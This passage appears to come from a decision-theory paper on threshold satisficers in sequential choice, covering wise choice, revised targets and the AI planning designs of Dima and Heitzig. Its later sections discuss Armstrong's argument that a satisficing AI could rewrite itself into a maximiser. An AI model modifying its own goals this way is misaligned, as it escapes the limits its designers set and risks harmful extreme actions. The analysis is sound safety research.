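Unlike Frieda, the satisficer can meet both standards. After heads, the 100 and the 60 both meet the first standard, because both are at least 50. Only the 100 meets the second, because the plan containing the 60 was unacceptable at the start. The satisficer's later self sacrifices nothing by taking the 100, because it finds the 100 acceptable anyway. The objection that a later self has no reason to sacrifice its present ends for past ones therefore doesn't apply.

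The paper also considers a third standard, which defines the agent's ends only by its attitudes to outcomes. It argues that without this standard we could not justify even the rule against statewise dominated options, because someone might value certainty enough to prefer a sure outcome to a lottery that was better in every state. If the satisficer's utilities define its ends in this way, D serves those ends worse than G followed by 100, however the coin lands. But the paper argues that agents who violate independence can avoid such results without changing their preferences. The satisficer can do so by taking the 100 after heads.

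The later self has no reason to abandon the plan, but it has no reason to keep it either, because its standard makes the 60 just as acceptable as the 100. The earlier self has to predict which one the later self will choose, and knowing that the 100 is acceptable is not enough for that. If the agent follows its plans until it has a positive reason to stop, as Rabinowicz assumes in one account of ties, the earlier self can count on the 100. It cannot if the agent picks at random, which the threshold rule allows.

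The objection applies again if the later self has a secondary aim that favours the 60, such as saving effort. Its complete rule then excludes the 100, so it can keep the plan only by acting against that rule because of an earlier evaluation. The satisficer is then in Frieda's position, although it would give up only a small saving in effort by keeping the plan.

The objection is even stronger if the agent's utility for the 100 outcome has since fallen to 45. Keeping the plan would then require the agent to take an unacceptable option when an acceptable one was available.

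### Wise choice

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) argued that an agent can have both foresight and preferences that adjust to its plans, a policy he calls wise choice. Sophisticated and resolute choice seem incompatible because each relies on an assumption that the other rejects. Sophisticated choosers assume separability, while resolute choosers assume reduction to normal form, meaning they evaluate a plan as if they could choose all of it at once. Wise choice rejects both assumptions.

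*Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz 2020) describes a wise chooser that uses backward induction. It predicts each later choice by considering what it now prefers on the supposition that it faces that choice, rather than simply applying its present preferences. What would be rational at that point may depend on what the agent has done, what it could have done, or which plan it adopted.

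In the coin example, a wise satisficer asks what it would do after heads if it had chosen G in order to get the 100. If it would keep to the plan and take the 100, G is worth 55 and it chooses G. If it knows it tends to forget its plans and take the 60, G is worth 35, and a maximise-when-short agent chooses D. A resolute chooser would not consider the possibility of forgetting, and a separable chooser could not use the plan as a reason to predict that it would take the 100.

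Frieda would have to reverse a strict preference to follow her plan, whereas the satisficer only has to break a tie. If the satisficer has a secondary aim of saving effort, following the plan has to take priority over that aim.

Rabinowicz also considers whether redescribing the agent's problem could turn wise choice into sophisticated choice, and concludes that it could, but with drawbacks and limits. The threshold rule adds another limit. Suppose we describe the 60 as "60 after breaking a plan" and subtract 5 from its utility because the agent dislikes breaking plans. The resulting 55 is still acceptable, so the later self may still take it. The dislike has to be worth more than 10 to rule it out. But if keeping plans is a secondary aim, it decides between acceptable options however weak it is.

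### Revising the target

The agent can achieve the same result without remembering a plan if it revises its threshold as events unfold. Let p be the probability of the branch the agent has reached, and let c be what the other branches contribute to the plan's expected utility. The plan as a whole reaches t only if the agent now gets at least

(t − c)/p.

In the coin example, the target after heads is (50 − 0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 90. A later self with this target has to reject the 60 and take the 100, so G is worth 55.

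In a longer tree, the agent repeats the calculation at each chance node. In the earlier two-toss problem, tails pays 30 on the first toss and 50 on the second. The target starts at 50, rises to (50 − 15)/0.5 = 70 after the first heads, and rises to (70 − 25)/0.5 = 90 after the second. The agent therefore has to toss again after the first heads instead of stopping with 40, and take the 100 after the second heads.

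A revised target also helps when no plan reaches t. If the coin in the original example has a 40 per cent chance of heads, the target after heads is (50 − 0.6 × 10)/0.4 = 110. Neither payoff reaches 110, so an agent that maximises when no option meets its target takes the 100. G then has an expected value of 46, which is more than D's 39.

An agent with choices to make on several branches has to divide the target between them. In the example with 60 or 40 on each side of the coin, the two targets must average 50. They could be 50 and 50, or 60 and 40, but the agent can never accept 40 on both sides, so it avoids the mistake that Machina's agent might make.

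A revised target constrains the agent less than McClennen's resolute choice does. If heads offered 100, 95 or 60, an agent with a target of 90 could take the 95 even if it had planned to take the 100. But its later choice still depends on the 10 it would have received on tails, so it gives up separability. It also stops being a threshold satisficer in the strict sense, because its threshold is no longer fixed. A later self that saw no reason to honour a plan could also see no reason to honour a revised target.

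### Designs that pass targets down the tree

Dima, Heitzig and colleagues use revised targets to plan the actions of AI systems. They want to avoid maximisation because an agent that maximises a badly specified measure may take extreme actions with harmful side effects. Their agent stores a set of acceptable expected totals and revises it at every step, so its next action depends on its memory as well as on the state of its environment.

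The set can contain a single number, in which case the agent aims for exactly that expected value. To pass the number down the tree, the agent compares it with the values of a few reference policies. The coin example needs two, and we can use one that takes the 100 after G and heads and one that takes the 60 there. At the start, these policies are worth 55 and 35, so a target of 50 is three quarters of the way from 35 to 55. The target keeps this relative position at the next step. After heads, the policies are worth 100 and 60, so the new target is 90, the same as the revised target above.

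To get exactly 90 after heads, the agent takes the 100 with probability 0.75 and the 60 with probability 0.25. This gives it an expected utility of 50 before the toss. The best plan has an expected utility of 55, but the agent was not trying to exceed 50.

An agent that starts with a range of acceptable values has more freedom, but it still cannot always take the best option. Suppose it may aim for anything from 50 to 55. Any expected value from 90 to 100 after heads would keep it within that range. However, Dima and colleagues describe an updating method that moves the centre of the range as if it were a single target and keeps the width the same if it fits. In the coin example, the centre moves from 52.5 to 95, so the new range is 92.5 to 97.5. The agent then has to randomise between the two payoffs, taking the 100 with a probability between about 0.81 and 0.94.

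Dima and colleagues also use the fact that any policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected total. For an agent that aims for 50, the counterpart is a habit of choosing G and then, after heads, taking the 100 three times out of four. The agent can use revised targets to find a suitable habit, but it does not need to remember the targets to follow the habit.

### Whether satisficers want to become maximisers

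A more drastic remedy is for the agent to stop being a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong considers a satisficer that can modify itself. Unless other agents penalise maximisers, maximising a utility function yields at least as much expected utility as satisficing it. A satisficer with a strategy for reaching its target could therefore turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the strategy. This is the easier way to reach the target if the strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple. Armstrong concludes that unless designers can rule out this change, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

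One commenter supports the claim with the example of a game show. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the show offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. The commenter assumes that as a satisficer she could not refuse the nine, so her expected total is 8.5. As a maximiser, she would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected total of 9. Only becoming a maximiser meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself as one.

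Sally's problem is the coin example without D. Her threshold permits her to refuse the nine, because refusing it leads to ten, which is also acceptable. She is certain to take the nine only if she always accepts the first satisfactory offer, as Simon's homeowner does. She could also meet her threshold by revising her target after a win to (9 − 0.5 × 8)/0.5 = 10.

The table shows how several such changes to the coin example affect the value of G, and how the agent would then choose between a sure 100 and a sure 60 in a separate decision with no earlier plan.

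| Change | Value of G | Separate choice between 100 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the choice of 100 after G and heads | 55 | either |
| Keep to any plan that is still acceptable | 55 | either |
| Pass down the target of 90 | 55 | either |
| Always break ties upwards | 55 | 100 |
| Become a maximiser | 55 | 100 |

If the agent would otherwise take the 60 after heads, making no change leaves it below 50. So it has reason to adopt one of these remedies, but its threshold gives it no reason to prefer one over another. Armstrong's argument favours becoming a maximiser because doing so is easy. But ease is a secondary aim here, and fixing a single choice may well be easier than rewriting the whole agent.

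A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change, although it would accept becoming a maximiser. When a commenter asks whether such an agent would be content to remain a satisficer, Armstrong replies that becoming a maximiser would meet the requirement, but remaining a satisficer might not.

Another commenter points out that some satisficers would not need to rewrite themselves. An agent that uses updateless decision theory picks the best overall strategy instead of the best move at each point, so it behaves like a resolute chooser. Armstrong infers that such a satisficer would already behave as a maximiser. It does so in the coin example, because only one plan reaches 50. But a further reply notes that when several strategies reach the threshold, the agent can still use its original tie-breaking rule, so it may settle for less than a maximiser would.

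### Replies that depend on what a satisficer is

Several replies to Armstrong apply to other kinds of satisficer. An agent that caps utility at its target would value nine and ten paperclips equally, so one commenter concludes that it would see no need to modify itself on the game show. Such an agent would also gain nothing by fixing its later choice in the coin example, because it values G at 30 whichever payoff it later takes. Armstrong answers that agents with capped utility are already maximisers, and that the remaining disagreement is about words.

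Another commenter imagines an agent that searches until it finds an action that is good enough. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers its options. It will turn itself into a maximiser if that option comes up before any other satisfactory one, which is likely if easier options come first and self-modification is easy.

Some definitions of a satisficer account for the resources used in deciding. Such an agent stops looking for improvements when the next one would take more resources than it is worth. The commenter who proposes this definition argues that the agent would not become a maximiser, because it takes into account the resources that maximising would require.

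An agent might also want an upper limit on its expected total. One commenter describes an agent that wants to expect more than eight paperclips but fewer than eleven, and argues that it would strictly prefer to remain a satisficer because a maximiser would overshoot. Whether a maximiser would overshoot depends on how much it could get. In the coin example, the agent that wants an expected utility between 50 and 80 has to take the 60 after heads, so if it remains a satisficer, it misses its range whether it chooses G or D. As a maximiser, it would have an expected utility of 55, which is within its range, so it too could accept becoming one.
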